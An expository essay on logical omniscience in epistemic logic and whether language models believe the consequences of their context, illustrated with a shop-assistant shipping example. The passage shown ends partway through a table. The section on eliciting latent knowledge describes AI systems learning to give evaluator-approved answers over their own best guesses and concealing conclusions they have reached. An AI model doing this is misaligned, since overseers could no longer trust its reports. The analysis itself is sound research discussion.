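# Logical omniscience and what language models believe or can justify

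## Belief in formal logic and the problem of logical omniscience

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that studies knowledge and belief. Its formulas express claims such as "Anna believes that it is raining" or "Anna knows that Ben knows that it is raining", and its rules determine which claims follow from others. Medieval logicians worked on such rules, and the English philosopher Ralph Strode set out a general system of them in 1387. The modern subject took shape in the 1950s, and its founding text is *Knowledge and Belief*, a 1962 book by the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. Economists and computer scientists now use epistemic logic as much as philosophers do.

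In the standard models of belief in formal logic, an agent believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it believes, however long the proof. Hintikka himself noticed this odd property, which logicians call logical omniscience. No person or computer has it. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, are a new case of the problem, since they can receive a rule and a fact in the same text and still produce an answer that contradicts what the two imply.

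### Belief as truth in every remaining world

Hintikka started from the idea that any claim about what someone believes divides the possible worlds into those that fit the belief and those that conflict with it. A possible world is one complete way things could be, as far as the language in use can describe them. An agent believes F when F is true in every world the agent has not ruled out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) has a small example. Zoe wants to know what is in the yard, and only two statements matter: p, "there is a hen in the yard", and q, "there is a dog in the yard". That leaves four worlds:

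- w1: a hen and a dog
- w2: a hen and no dog
- w3: a dog and no hen
- w4: neither

Zoe cannot see the yard, but her hearing is good. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks. She hears clucking, which rules out w3 and w4 and leaves w1 and w2. Both contain a hen but only one contains a dog, so Zoe knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

The general definition uses a set of worlds, a list of which basic statements are true in each, and a relation R that links every world to the worlds the agent cannot rule out when in it. Then □F, "the agent believes (or knows) F", is true in a world w exactly when F is true in every world that R links w to. Justification logic, a later family of systems, adds the reason for the belief to the formula, which □F leaves out.

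Knowledge and belief differ only in the conditions on R. For knowledge, logicians link each world to itself, so an agent can never rule out the actual world and whatever it knows is true. Logics of belief drop this condition, so an agent can rule out the actual world and believe something false, as Zoe does if the clucking came from a recording. Most of them do require that at least one world remains. Otherwise, an agent with contradictory information would have no worlds left, and it would believe everything, because any statement counts as true in all of the remaining worlds when there are none.

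Even if Zoe is consistent, she believes a great deal. She knows that there is a hen or a dog, and that if there is a dog there is also a hen, even if she has never thought about either. This does little harm with two basic statements. But every world in these models obeys the laws of logic, so wherever p is true, everything that follows from p is also true. An agent who believes p therefore believes all of its consequences, whichever worlds remain.

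### Two harmless principles and what they add up to

The same result comes out of the axioms. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, trace the problem to two principles that virtually every logic of knowledge contains. Distribution is the axiom

□(A→B) → (□A→□B).

If the agent believes A and believes that A implies B, it also believes B by modus ponens. Under the rule of necessitation, if A is provable, so is □A ("the agent believes A"), which means the agent recognises the truths of logic. Both principles sound like modest demands on a rational agent.

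Together they yield closure under entailment in full. Suppose an agent believes A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, and these premises entail F.

1. Because the premises entail F, the formula A₁→(A₂→(…→(Aₙ→F))) is provable.
2. By necessitation, the agent believes that formula.
3. By distribution, since it also believes A₁, it believes A₂→(…→(Aₙ→F)).
4. Repeating step 3 with A₂, then A₃, and so on up to Aₙ leaves □F.

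With no premises at all, necessitation alone gives belief in every logical truth.

Adjusting R cannot remove this result, because distribution holds whatever properties R has. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anyone who uses models of this kind has to accept distribution. Other principles about knowledge each depend on some property of R. For example, "whatever is known is true" is guaranteed only if every world links to itself. Avoiding the result therefore requires changing something other than R, for instance by admitting worlds in which contradictions hold.

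Logical omniscience has weaker and stronger forms. Artemov and Kuznets list six, which they take from *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi.

| Form | What it states | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of valid formulas | If A is provable, the agent believes A | Unlimited reasoning |
| Closure under logical implication | If B follows from A, an agent that believes A believes B | Unlimited reasoning |
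| Closure under logical equivalence | If A and B follow from each other, an agent that believes A believes B | Unlimited reasoning |
| Closure under valid implication | If A→B is provable, an agent that believes A believes B | Unlimited reasoning |
| Closure under material implication | An agent that believes A→B and believes A believes B | One step (modus ponens) |
| Closure under conjunction | An agent that believes A and believes B believes "A and B" | One step (joining two beliefs) |

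The top four rows set no limit on the length of the proof of A, or of B from A, so an agent could satisfy them only by finding every such proof. The bottom two rows require a single step that anyone competent can make, and an agent that could not make it would hardly count as a reasoner.

Long proofs consist of short steps. An agent that believes the axioms of logic and never fails at modus ponens believes every theorem, because modus ponens eventually reaches every theorem from the axioms. So the bottom rows, applied without limit, imply the top ones. Artemov and Kuznets conclude that no yes-or-no rule about which inferences an agent can make will keep it rational without making it logically omniscient, and they propose measuring how much effort reasoning takes instead. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes a solution as the right balance between idealisation and the agents' logical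 abilities. That is fair, but it restates the difficulty, because a real reasoner stops somewhere in a proof and no particular step looks like a reasonable place to stop.

### The factors of 8051

A problem from a school mathematics contest illustrates the gap. In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the number theorist Carl Pomerance recalls having five minutes, around 1960, to factor 8051 without a calculator. He was good at arithmetic and was sure he could try every possible divisor up to the square root, about 90, in that time. But he suspected a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, and started dividing too late to solve the problem. The trick was to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

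The young Pomerance needed no further contingent facts to factor 8051, because the rules of arithmetic settle its factors and he knew those rules. If the rules are true in every world that he has not ruled out, then so is "8051 = 83 × 97", and the possible-worlds model implies that he knows the answer before he does any calculation. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) rejects as absurd the general consequence that someone who knows Peano's axioms, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, would know every theorem that follows from them.

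The contestant needed only five more minutes, but some answers that follow from simple rules are beyond both people and computers. Artemov and Kuznets give the examples of factoring the product of two very large primes and finding a chess strategy that never loses. The limit also changes over time, though the logic stays the same. Pomerance reports that in 1970 it was barely possible to factor a hard 20-digit number, and that by 1996 a new method had factored one of 130 digits.

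The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Logical omniscience* that such a person typically has the relevant information but fails to access it. Suppose a weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend explains afterwards that the opponent's bishop can move to a certain square, leaving the player only two replies, both of which lose. The player already knew how the bishop moves and every other step of the explanation, but did not put these facts together in a form that could guide the move. Schwarz adds that people often manage to combine two or three relevant facts but fail with seven or eight, a pattern that simple models of a divided mind do not explain.

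Some apparent failures of logical omniscience are easier to explain. A person who says "I don't know if a dodecahedron has 12 faces" may just not know what "dodecahedron" means. That does not explain why the chess player misses the mate. Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, argues that working out which consequences an agent can reach requires the study of meaning, the theory of computation and the philosophy of mind as well as logic. The chess case supports at least part of this, since one cannot predict who will miss the mate from the rules of chess alone.

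### What the idealisation is for

Every science idealises, so the fact that real agents are not logically omniscient does not by itself refute the model. In a 1991 paper, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker asked what this idealisation is meant to achieve. Closure under entailment can be read as a description of the agent, a norm for the agent, or an account of what the agent's information contains, and each reading must be judged on different evidence.

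Closure is false as a description but perhaps close enough, like the frictionless plane in physics. Yap's *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology* defends epistemic logic along these lines, comparing its models with the idealised models of the sciences. The comparison suggests a test, since a physicist can usually estimate how much difference friction makes and add it back to the model. Closure is a good approximation for Zoe's hen. For a hard factoring problem, however, it attributes knowledge that nobody has, and the model has no term for effort that one could add back. Closure fails even for tic-tac-toe, since adults who know the rules sometimes lose. Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, called the assumption that everyone knows all the consequences of what they know "obviously mistaken". Stalnaker also objected that computation makes no sense as an activity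 of an agent that already has every answer, which is a particular problem when the agent is a computer.

If closure is a norm for what an agent ought to believe, an agent's failure to meet it is no longer evidence against it. But the norm is still severe, because it implies that a contestant who needs six minutes for 8051 reasons defectively, when it is more natural to call him slow. Hintikka's early proposal was gentler. He refused to call someone inconsistent for missing a distant consequence of what they know, and said only that denying the consequence would be "indefensible". Critics replied that even calling the denial indefensible faults the person's position, when the fault lies in their limited powers.

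A recent version of the norm, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) applies to language models, concerns assertion. Someone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France is also committed to other claims, such as that Paris is a city in France and that France is a sovereign country, and cannot coherently deny them. This norm is much weaker than full closure, because the speaker only has to avoid denying the consequences of an assertion, not work them all out. It also covers more than formal logic, since the link between "capital" and "city" comes from the meaning of the words. For a system that answers questions, it is easier to apply than full closure because a tester can ask a follow-up question and check whether the answers conflict.

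The remaining option is to read □F as "F is part of what the agent's information contains", whether or not the agent has worked it out. Logicians call this implicit belief, as opposed to explicit belief, which is what the agent actually holds. Closure is correct on this reading. For example, a large number determines its factors, so anyone who has the number has the factors in this sense. That includes an eavesdropper who has only the public half of a common kind of encryption key, even though the system's security depends on the eavesdropper being unable to extract the factors. We usually want to know what an agent will say or do next, and we can't predict that from an account of its implicit beliefs.

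### Language models, and a parcel

A language model is a program that continues text using a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, first so that the model predicts the next piece of text across a huge body of documents, then so that its answers are useful. The weights normally stay fixed after training. For each answer, the model receives a context, which is all the text it is given, including instructions, documents, earlier messages and the question. It uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of errors in language models, also describes generation as a sequence of choices that each depend on the text so far.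 Because the draw is random, the same question can receive different answers.

This procedure has no stage that derives all the consequences of the context. The model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Many models do more computation before answering by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning. For example, once a model has written that the first square above 8051 is 8100, that line is part of the context and later steps can use it. More steps let the model derive more consequences, but some consequences will always need longer proofs.

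Customers and employees usually deal with a deployed system rather than a model alone. The system combines the model with a company's instructions, a search over its documents, tools such as a calculator or a database, and software that passes the results back into the context. A fact that is absent from the weights can therefore still reach the model through a document or a tool. Some systems also check the answer before a person sees it.

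Suppose an online shop uses such an assistant. The assistant's context contains the shop's rule, "orders above 50 euros ship free", and a record of a customer's order for 62 euros. The customer asks what shipping will cost. Let p now stand for "this order is above 50 euros" and q for "this order ships free". Applied to this order, the rule is p→q, and the record shows that p is true.

The four combinations of p and q are the same as in Zoe's yard. The rule excludes the world in which the order is above 50 euros and does not ship free. The record excludes both worlds in which the order is 50 euros or less. One world remains, and q is true in it. If the assistant believes the rule and the record, then in the possible-worlds model it must also believe that the order ships free. The axioms give the same result, since distribution derives □q from □(p→q) and □p in one step. This is about as easy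 as inference gets, but someone or something still has to notice that 62 is more than 50 and that a rule about orders covers this order, which the notation doesn't show.

The real assistant may write that shipping is free. It may also quote a charge of 4.90 euros, perhaps because sampling produced a different answer, or because the rule was in the middle of forty pages of terms and conditions. If it accepts both the rule and the record and still quotes the charge, closure does not describe it accurately. The answer also breaches the norm, since it denies something the assistant's other claims commit it to. The context still contains q. If the shop had also left in the context an old page with a policy that no order ships free, the rule, the record and that page together would exclude all four worlds, and an assistant that believed all three would, in the model, believe every proposition.

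In another case, the customer never asks about shipping. The assistant has both the rule and the record in its context but writes nothing about q, so its output alone does not settle whether it believes that the order ships free.

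## What in a language model could count as a belief

To find out whether the silent shop assistant believes that the order ships free, one could ask it, compute how likely it is to say yes, examine its internal activity while it processes the sentence "this order ships free", or work out which beliefs would make sense of everything it does. Each method corresponds to a different idea of what a belief is. Some of these ideas allow a model to believe the rule and the record without believing the consequence, while others rule this out by definition.

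### What the model would say if asked

The simplest account is that a model believes p if it would say so when asked. This is a version of what philosophers call dispositionalism, the view that believing p is being disposed to behave as if p were true. Dispositionalism explains how people can believe things they have never put into words, such as that their kitchen is smaller than Paris. On the simplest account, the silent assistant believes that the order ships free if it would answer "free" to the customer's question. The account doesn't guarantee closure, since a model could answer correctly about the rule and the record but wrongly about shipping.

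Oddly, this account counts a model as having believed an answer all along even if it had to work the answer out when asked. For example, a current model asked for the factors of 8051 will find 83 × 97 once it has written out its reasoning. What a model believes then depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. If the tester allows none, belief in this sense is close to explicit belief, and it approaches implicit belief as the tester allows more.

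An answer must also be an assertion to count as evidence of belief. People often say things without vouching for them, for instance when they read from a script. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence can be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, but nobody can sensibly assert it.

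In epistemic logic, the sentence "p, but I don't believe p" is written p ∧ ¬□p, where □p means that the agent believes p. The sentence is true in many worlds, but a consistent agent cannot believe it if the agent also believes that it has the beliefs it has (□p → □□p). An agent that believes the whole sentence believes both halves, so □p and □¬□p hold. □□p follows from □p, so the agent believes both □p and its negation.

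In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested twelve models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven models with public weights from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. For each of 200 propositions, they asked whether a speaker named Robin makes sense in saying "p, but I don't believe that". Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than harmless ones ("p, but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("p, but it isn't"), which is the same order in which people rank them.

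The researchers then used the same words in a different situation, where Robin reads "The side gate is closed" from a school worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that". Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they did not. Acceptance of the harmless sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points in the same setting, so most models were responding to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud.

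A model can classify Robin's speech correctly without having any beliefs of its own, and it may not even be reasoning about Robin. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences. The distinction still matters in the shop. If a customer asks what an old page says and the assistant replies "delivery costs 4.90 euros", it is reporting what the page says, and its words don't show that it believes this order will cost that much.

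### How strongly the model assents

A single answer does not show the token probabilities from which the software drew it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use these probabilities to define a model's credence, its degree of belief between 0 and 1. Their Minimal Assent Connection starts from the probability that the model continues "Is it the case that p?" with "yes". A model can also agree by writing "sure" or "I couldn't agree more", so they add up the probabilities of all such replies and call the total as(p), for assent. Replies such as "no" and "never" give ds(p), for dissent. Replies that avoid the question should not count against p, so they divide by assent and dissent alone:

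cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose someone asks the shop's assistant whether an order ships free. Replies that assent have a total probability of 0.60, replies that dissent have 0.20, and other replies, such as an offer to fetch a colleague, have the remaining 0.20. The assistant's credence is then 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that using only "yes" and "no" may be enough for practical purposes.

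Nothing in the formula connects one proposition with another. The questions about the rule, the record and shipping each yield a number, and these numbers can be inconsistent. Even the credences in p and not-p need not add up to 1. The definition is meant to fix what a model's credences are and leave open whether they are coherent. Coherent credences would not guarantee closure either, if "believes" means "has a credence of at least 0.9". A model with a credence of 0.9 in the rule and 0.9 in the record can coherently have a credence of only 0.8 in free shipping, because the two 0.1 chances of error may add up.

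The definition covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it fails for a model that has learned to lie, as Hofweber and colleagues accept. If the model writes a chain of thought, a tester also has to decide whether to measure assent before or after it. The two results could differ greatly for a claim like "8051 is 83 × 97".

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that even if models have credences, present methods may not track them. When a tester asks a model how confident it is, the reply is one random draw from several possible replies. A tester can instead ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, but the spread depends on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature, which controls how evenly the software distributes probability over the tokens. A low enough temperature makes almost any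 model look certain. Keeling and Street think a tester can avoid this distortion by sampling from the full distribution at the temperature used in training, but they still see no explanation of why the frequencies should match a credence.

They also consider a formula based on token probabilities, in effect the Minimal Assent Connection, and reject it for two reasons. The formula leaves out replies such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which express an attitude to p just as "yes" does. The result also depends on how the question is worded. A model can assign different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although both questions concern the same proposition.

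The best reply on hedges is in the paper by Hofweber and colleagues, which does not mention Keeling and Street. Someone who says "I am quite sure that p" asserts p and also comments on their own confidence. There is good reason to leave the comment out when calculating the credence, because otherwise a tester could not use the credence to check whether the comment was appropriate. But the reply works only when there is an assertion to separate from the comment, and a bare "probably not" contains none. If a model gives "probably not" a probability of 0.90, "yes" 0.08 and "no" 0.02, its credence in p by the formula is 0.8, although it will nearly always call p improbable.

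One can also call a model incoherent if its credence in p changes with the phrasing, just as one would if its credences in p and not-p added up to more than 1. People's answers shift with the wording too. But then each credence belongs to a question in particular words, whereas entailment holds between propositions. So a tester who finds a mismatch between the model's credences in the shop's rule and in its consequence should check that it is larger than the mismatch between its credences in two phrasings of the rule.

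### What a probe finds inside

Researchers can also look inside the model. While it processes a sentence, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small separate program that learns to predict something from them. The method works well when the target is clear. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. To look for beliefs, researchers train a probe on true and false sentences, hoping it will pick up whatever the model uses to mark a sentence as true.

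Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four conditions for treating what a probe finds as a belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on settled questions that the model should get right, the probe's readings are mostly correct.
- Coherence: the readings are roughly consistent, survive rewording and extend to compounds such as "A and B".
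- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations works for cities, numbers, people and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces text.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found a belief. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false sentences well. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the level of guessing. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone isn't enough either, since "true in some other possible world" obeys the laws of logic just as well as "true" does.

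Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by altering its activations and seeing how the output changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

The coherence condition makes some closure under logical consequence part of the concept of belief. If a representation regularly marked rules and records as true but their obvious consequences as false, Herrmann and Levinstein would hesitate to call it belief at all, whereas Hofweber and colleagues could call it irrational belief. Both would accept an occasional lapse. Anyone who counts a model's inconsistencies therefore needs some view of how many a believer can have.

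The probe results date from 2022 to 2024 and come from much weaker models than today's. They give some evidence against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark found that even affirmative and negative sentences about cities seemed to differ in how the activations encode truth. They also found that probes for more complex compound sentences work better at later layers. This may be because the model evaluates A, then B, and only then "A and B". If so, even joining two beliefs takes computation, and a model's fixed number of layers limits how many such steps it can complete before the next token.

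### Beliefs that make sense of behaviour

Interpretationists care less about what is inside a system. They hold that it has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour and the behaviour is complex enough. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Stalnaker's version, in which an agent that believes p tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if p and its other beliefs were true.

This view again implies closure. The order ships free in every world where the shop's rule and the record are both true, so acting in ways that would succeed in all of those worlds includes acting as if it ships free. If the assistant acts on the premises in one reply and against the conclusion in the next, an interpreter who holds this view has to describe the assistant differently, for instance by denying that it believes the rule, because the interpreter can't remove only the belief in the conclusion.

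A small change in the prompt can change what a language model does, which makes it hard to infer the model's beliefs from its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they sketch two replies. The first is that each session with a model may be a separate agent with its own beliefs. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the outputs, and the model sometimes says what it does not believe.

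Treating two conversations as separate agents would explain a contradiction between them, but not the parcel example, where the rule, the record and the wrong charge all occur in one session. Insincerity could explain the parcel example, but it could explain any wrong answer, so that explanation needs evidence besides the answers, such as results from a probe.

The actions of coding agents, which plan and carry out long software tasks, give an interpreter more evidence of belief than answers do. If an agent changes a function and then updates every file that calls it, it has acted on a consequence of what it read without being asked about that consequence. The silent assistant could provide similar evidence by issuing an invoice with no shipping charge. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe coding agents in terms of beliefs and plans. But they leave open whether the agents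 really have them, partly because users set the agents' goals and partly because the agents they consider start every session with no memory of the last.

### Five definitions of knowledge

If knowledge requires belief, a definition of knowledge may add its own requirement that beliefs be coherent. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) restates five definitions of knowledge from philosophy for language models.

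| Definition | A model knows p when | Demand on related beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p, everything that p entails, and nothing that entails not-p | Full closure and consistency |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and there is a justification that people can at least partly interpret | None stated |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | None stated |
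| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at the truth | None stated |
| Correct prediction | the model probably meets the true-belief definition for p and for relevant claims that follow from it | Closure for relevant claims, with high probability |

The true-belief definition goes back to the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who held that every belief belongs to a system of beliefs. That is plausible, but the formal version requires far more, since a model must believe everything that follows from what it knows. Every logical truth follows from "platypuses are mammals", so a model that knew this would have to believe all logical truths. No person or model knows anything in this sense, and a tester can check only a few of the consequences.

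Fierro and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, against different definitions of knowledge. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not meet the true-belief definition. It meets the correct-prediction definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly every time, and the justified-belief definition because it gave a sound step-by-step explanation of why platypuses are mammals.

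Whether this is a failure is debatable, because "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a rough generalisation, like "birds fly", which penguins do not refute. In its longer explanation, the model described platypuses as an exception among mammals. A tester has to establish that such an answer means "no mammal lays eggs" before counting it as a breach of closure.

Closure also follows from the formal definitions that Fierro and colleagues give in an appendix. They build these on S4, a standard logic of knowledge that includes distribution, so closure applies even to justified knowledge, although its definition in words does not require it. They write the justification as t:φ, in the notation of justification logic, and leave open how such justifications combine.

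### When a model ought to be coherent

A model that contradicts itself is irrational only if norms of coherence apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues argue that these norms apply to some models and not to others. They start from the idea that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If someone imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant, the imagining is not defective just because it is false, but a false belief with the same content would be.

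A model that has only learned to predict text has, they argue, no internal states whose function is to be true. Its states only need to help predict the text, which contradicts itself. Even an accurate internal picture of the world would be just a means to better predictions. If people then train the model by rewarding truthful answers, its states can acquire the function of being true. Training on text chosen for its truth, or a suitable connection to a camera, might have the same effect. The world contains no contradictions, so beliefs that are supposed to fit it should not contradict one another.

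The distinction between training on text and training on rewards from people looks too sharp. The function of a heart is to pump blood, although natural selection favoured hearts only because they helped animals survive and reproduce. Training on text could likewise favour an internal state because it tracks the truth about physics, and tracking that truth could then be its function. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about representation in general. People, meanwhile, reward answers they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues concede, and people can be mistaken or inconsistent.

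Even if a model's beliefs aim at truth, it is unclear how much coherence that requires. A model that believes both p and not-p has at least one false belief, so the argument supports a norm against contradiction. It does not support closure, because the silent assistant can believe the rule and the record, have no view about shipping, and still have no false belief. The argument therefore supports only a norm like the modest one for assertion, under which speakers should not deny the consequences of what they have said.

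The demand on credences is much stronger. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the credences of a model trained for truthfulness ought to obey the laws of probability, which give every logical truth probability 1. This would be reasonable if a model had credences only in claims it had considered, but the Minimal Assent Connection gives it a credence in any proposition that someone could ask it about. Together, the two proposals make logical omniscience a norm, since they imply that the model ought to have a credence of 1 in every logical truth that anyone could ask it about.

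It is also hard to tell whether a model is breaking the norm, because it may have copied a contradiction from its training text. Hofweber and colleagues therefore propose training models on text whose consistency researchers control. They report that in a companion experiment, a model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in such text, which they take as largely a good sign for the norms. But a model that merely copied its data would show the same pattern.

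### Formal work that assumes closure

Some recent formal work on AI assumes that a system draws the consequences of its beliefs. One example concerns eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of how to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including things its developers cannot check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent a system's beliefs as a causal model, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities for each variable given its causes. In their example, a weather reporter sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and has to say whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. The honest answer is the one most probable in the system's own causal model, given what it has observed. That answer can be false if the system's model or information is poor.

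In a footnote, Friedl and colleagues assume that all agents make optimal use of their world models. Under this assumption, every question within the world model has an honest answer, whether or not the system has worked it out. The assumption also supports their result that a system with enough capability and information is truthful whenever it is honest, since a system with an accurate picture of the weather will give accurate answers only if it calculates correctly.

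Above all, the assumption isolates a difficulty that isn't caused by poor reasoning. A system may learn to give the answers its evaluator would approve instead of its own best guesses. If the evaluator made no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a system that gives approved answers and one that gives its best guesses look equally good in training. A training method that does not distinguish between equally capable systems therefore cannot guarantee an honest one.

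The assumption leaves out cases like the contestant asked whether 8051 is prime. If the rules of arithmetic are part of his model of the world, the answer "no" has probability 1 in that model, so he counts as dishonest if he runs out of time and sincerely guesses "yes". The shop assistant that overlooks the rule and quotes 4.90 euros also counts as dishonest, just like one that has worked out that shipping is free and conceals it. Detecting deception requires telling these two assistants apart, which a definition based on implicit belief can't do. The impossibility result probably does not depend on the idealisation. Limited reasoning doesn't obviously guarantee honesty either, though it might make one kind of system easier to train than the other.

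*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) describes a model's behaviour using a set of possible situations, a probability distribution over them that depends on the context (the prompt), and a separate rule for turning a situation and a context into text. A context "settles" a claim if it gives the claim probability 1. The paper proves that the claims a context settles are closed under logical consequence. Each settled premise is false only in situations with a total probability of 0. For any finite number of premises, the situations where at least one is false still have a total probability of 0, and the conclusion is true in all the others. This is Hintikka's model with "has probability 0" in place of "the agent has ruled out".

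The approach defines exactly when the examples in a prompt determine an answer. Suppose a hidden rule multiplies two inputs by fixed whole numbers, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by 7. The examples (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → 5 reveal both numbers, so they determine the answer for (1, 1): 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. With only the first example, seven rules remain possible, and the answer could be any number from 0 to 6. Alpay and Alakkad prove that, for hidden rules of this kind, the examples determine the answer to a new case exactly when its inputs are a sum of multiples of the examples' inputs.

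Alpay and Alakkad distinguish the answer a context settles from the answer a real model gives. The rule that produces text may put most of its probability on a wrong answer. In the parcel example, the context can settle that the order ships free while the assistant quotes a charge. They also do not claim that a model's activations contain the situations. Because the text rule can depart from the settled answer, the observed text does not determine which situations to use. One could describe any model with a single situation and have the text rule account for all the output, and closure would still hold. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that a model believes the consequences of its prompt.

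## How often language models deny what follows from their own answers

The simplest test of whether a language model accepts the consequences of its own answers uses three separate conversations. The tester asks whether whales are mammals in the first, whether all mammals have lungs in the second, and whether whales have lungs in the third. The model cannot see its earlier answers. If it answers yes, yes and no, it has affirmed two premises and denied their conclusion, which violates closure under entailment. The tester repeats this with many sets of questions and counts the violations.

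The count means little without a baseline, because random errors alone produce violations. Suppose a model affirms each of two premises 95% of the time and the conclusion 90% of the time, and the three answers vary independently. The probability that it affirms both premises and denies the conclusion is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.09,

so about 9% of trials show a violation. This model has no particular trouble with logic. It gets most questions right, and when it gets a conclusion wrong it has usually got the premises right. If it affirmed the conclusion 99% of the time, the figure would fall to about 0.9%. To find the baseline for a real model, a tester has to ask every question several times and record how often the model affirms it.

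A violation can have two causes besides chance. The model may never have held one of the premises firmly, so its answer changes with the context. Or it may hold both premises but fail to carry out the inference. Counting violations does not separate these causes, but the design of a test can. If the tester writes the premises into the prompt and tells the model to assume them, it matters much less whether the model believed them before. If the software always takes the most probable token (a temperature of 0), random sampling cannot be the cause.

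### Questions in separate conversations

*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, applies the separate-conversation test on a large scale. Its benchmark, ECF-Bench, has 3,200 sets of questions about propositional logic, classification (as with whales and mammals) and longer chains of inference. Z3, a program that decides whether formulas can all be true together, certified the correct answers. All seven models violated closure, at rates from 17% to 58% depending on the depth and structure of the reasoning.

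Independent errors could produce the 17% rate but could hardly produce the 58% rate, which would require a model to deny more than half of the conclusions. If a model affirms each of two premises 92% of the time and the conclusion 80% of the time, it will affirm both premises and deny the conclusion about 17% of the time by chance. So the lower end of the range may show only that conclusions are harder questions than premises.

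The same arithmetic applies to *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, which tested eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and o3, on 493 sets of logically related questions (1,904 questions in all). The best model, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets. That is about the rate one would expect from its accuracy. A set contains 3.9 questions on average, so if a set counts as consistent only when every answer in it is right, a model with independent errors would be consistent on about 0.83^3.9, or 48%, of the sets.

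That explanation does not fit every model in the study. The gap between accuracy on single questions and consistency on sets reached 57 points, but independent and equally likely errors can produce a gap of at most about 46 points in sets of this size. At least one model's errors must have been spread unusually evenly over the sets. This would happen if most sets contained one kind of question that the model regularly got wrong, such as a question that restates a conditional as its contrapositive ("if not B, then not A" for "if A, then B").

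### Premises that were never firmly held

In experiments that began in the fall of 2025, *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) challenged leading models on factual, mathematical and logical claims over several turns of conversation. Every model eventually either accepted what it had first rejected or suspended judgement, typically after three to eight turns. The researchers kept adapting their challenges until something worked, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Some newer models resisted social pressure that had worked on earlier ones and changed their positions only after further argument.

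A premise can also shift without any argument. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, describe a model as a mixture of views. Each view makes every basic statement either true or false, like a possible world, and has a probability. Every single view obeys the laws of logic, but the model's answers as a whole need not. Suppose the shop's assistant has three equally likely views about the parcel, where p is "this order is above 50 euros" and q is "this order ships free":

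| View | p | p→q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | true | true | true |
| Second | false | true | false |
| Third | true | false | false |

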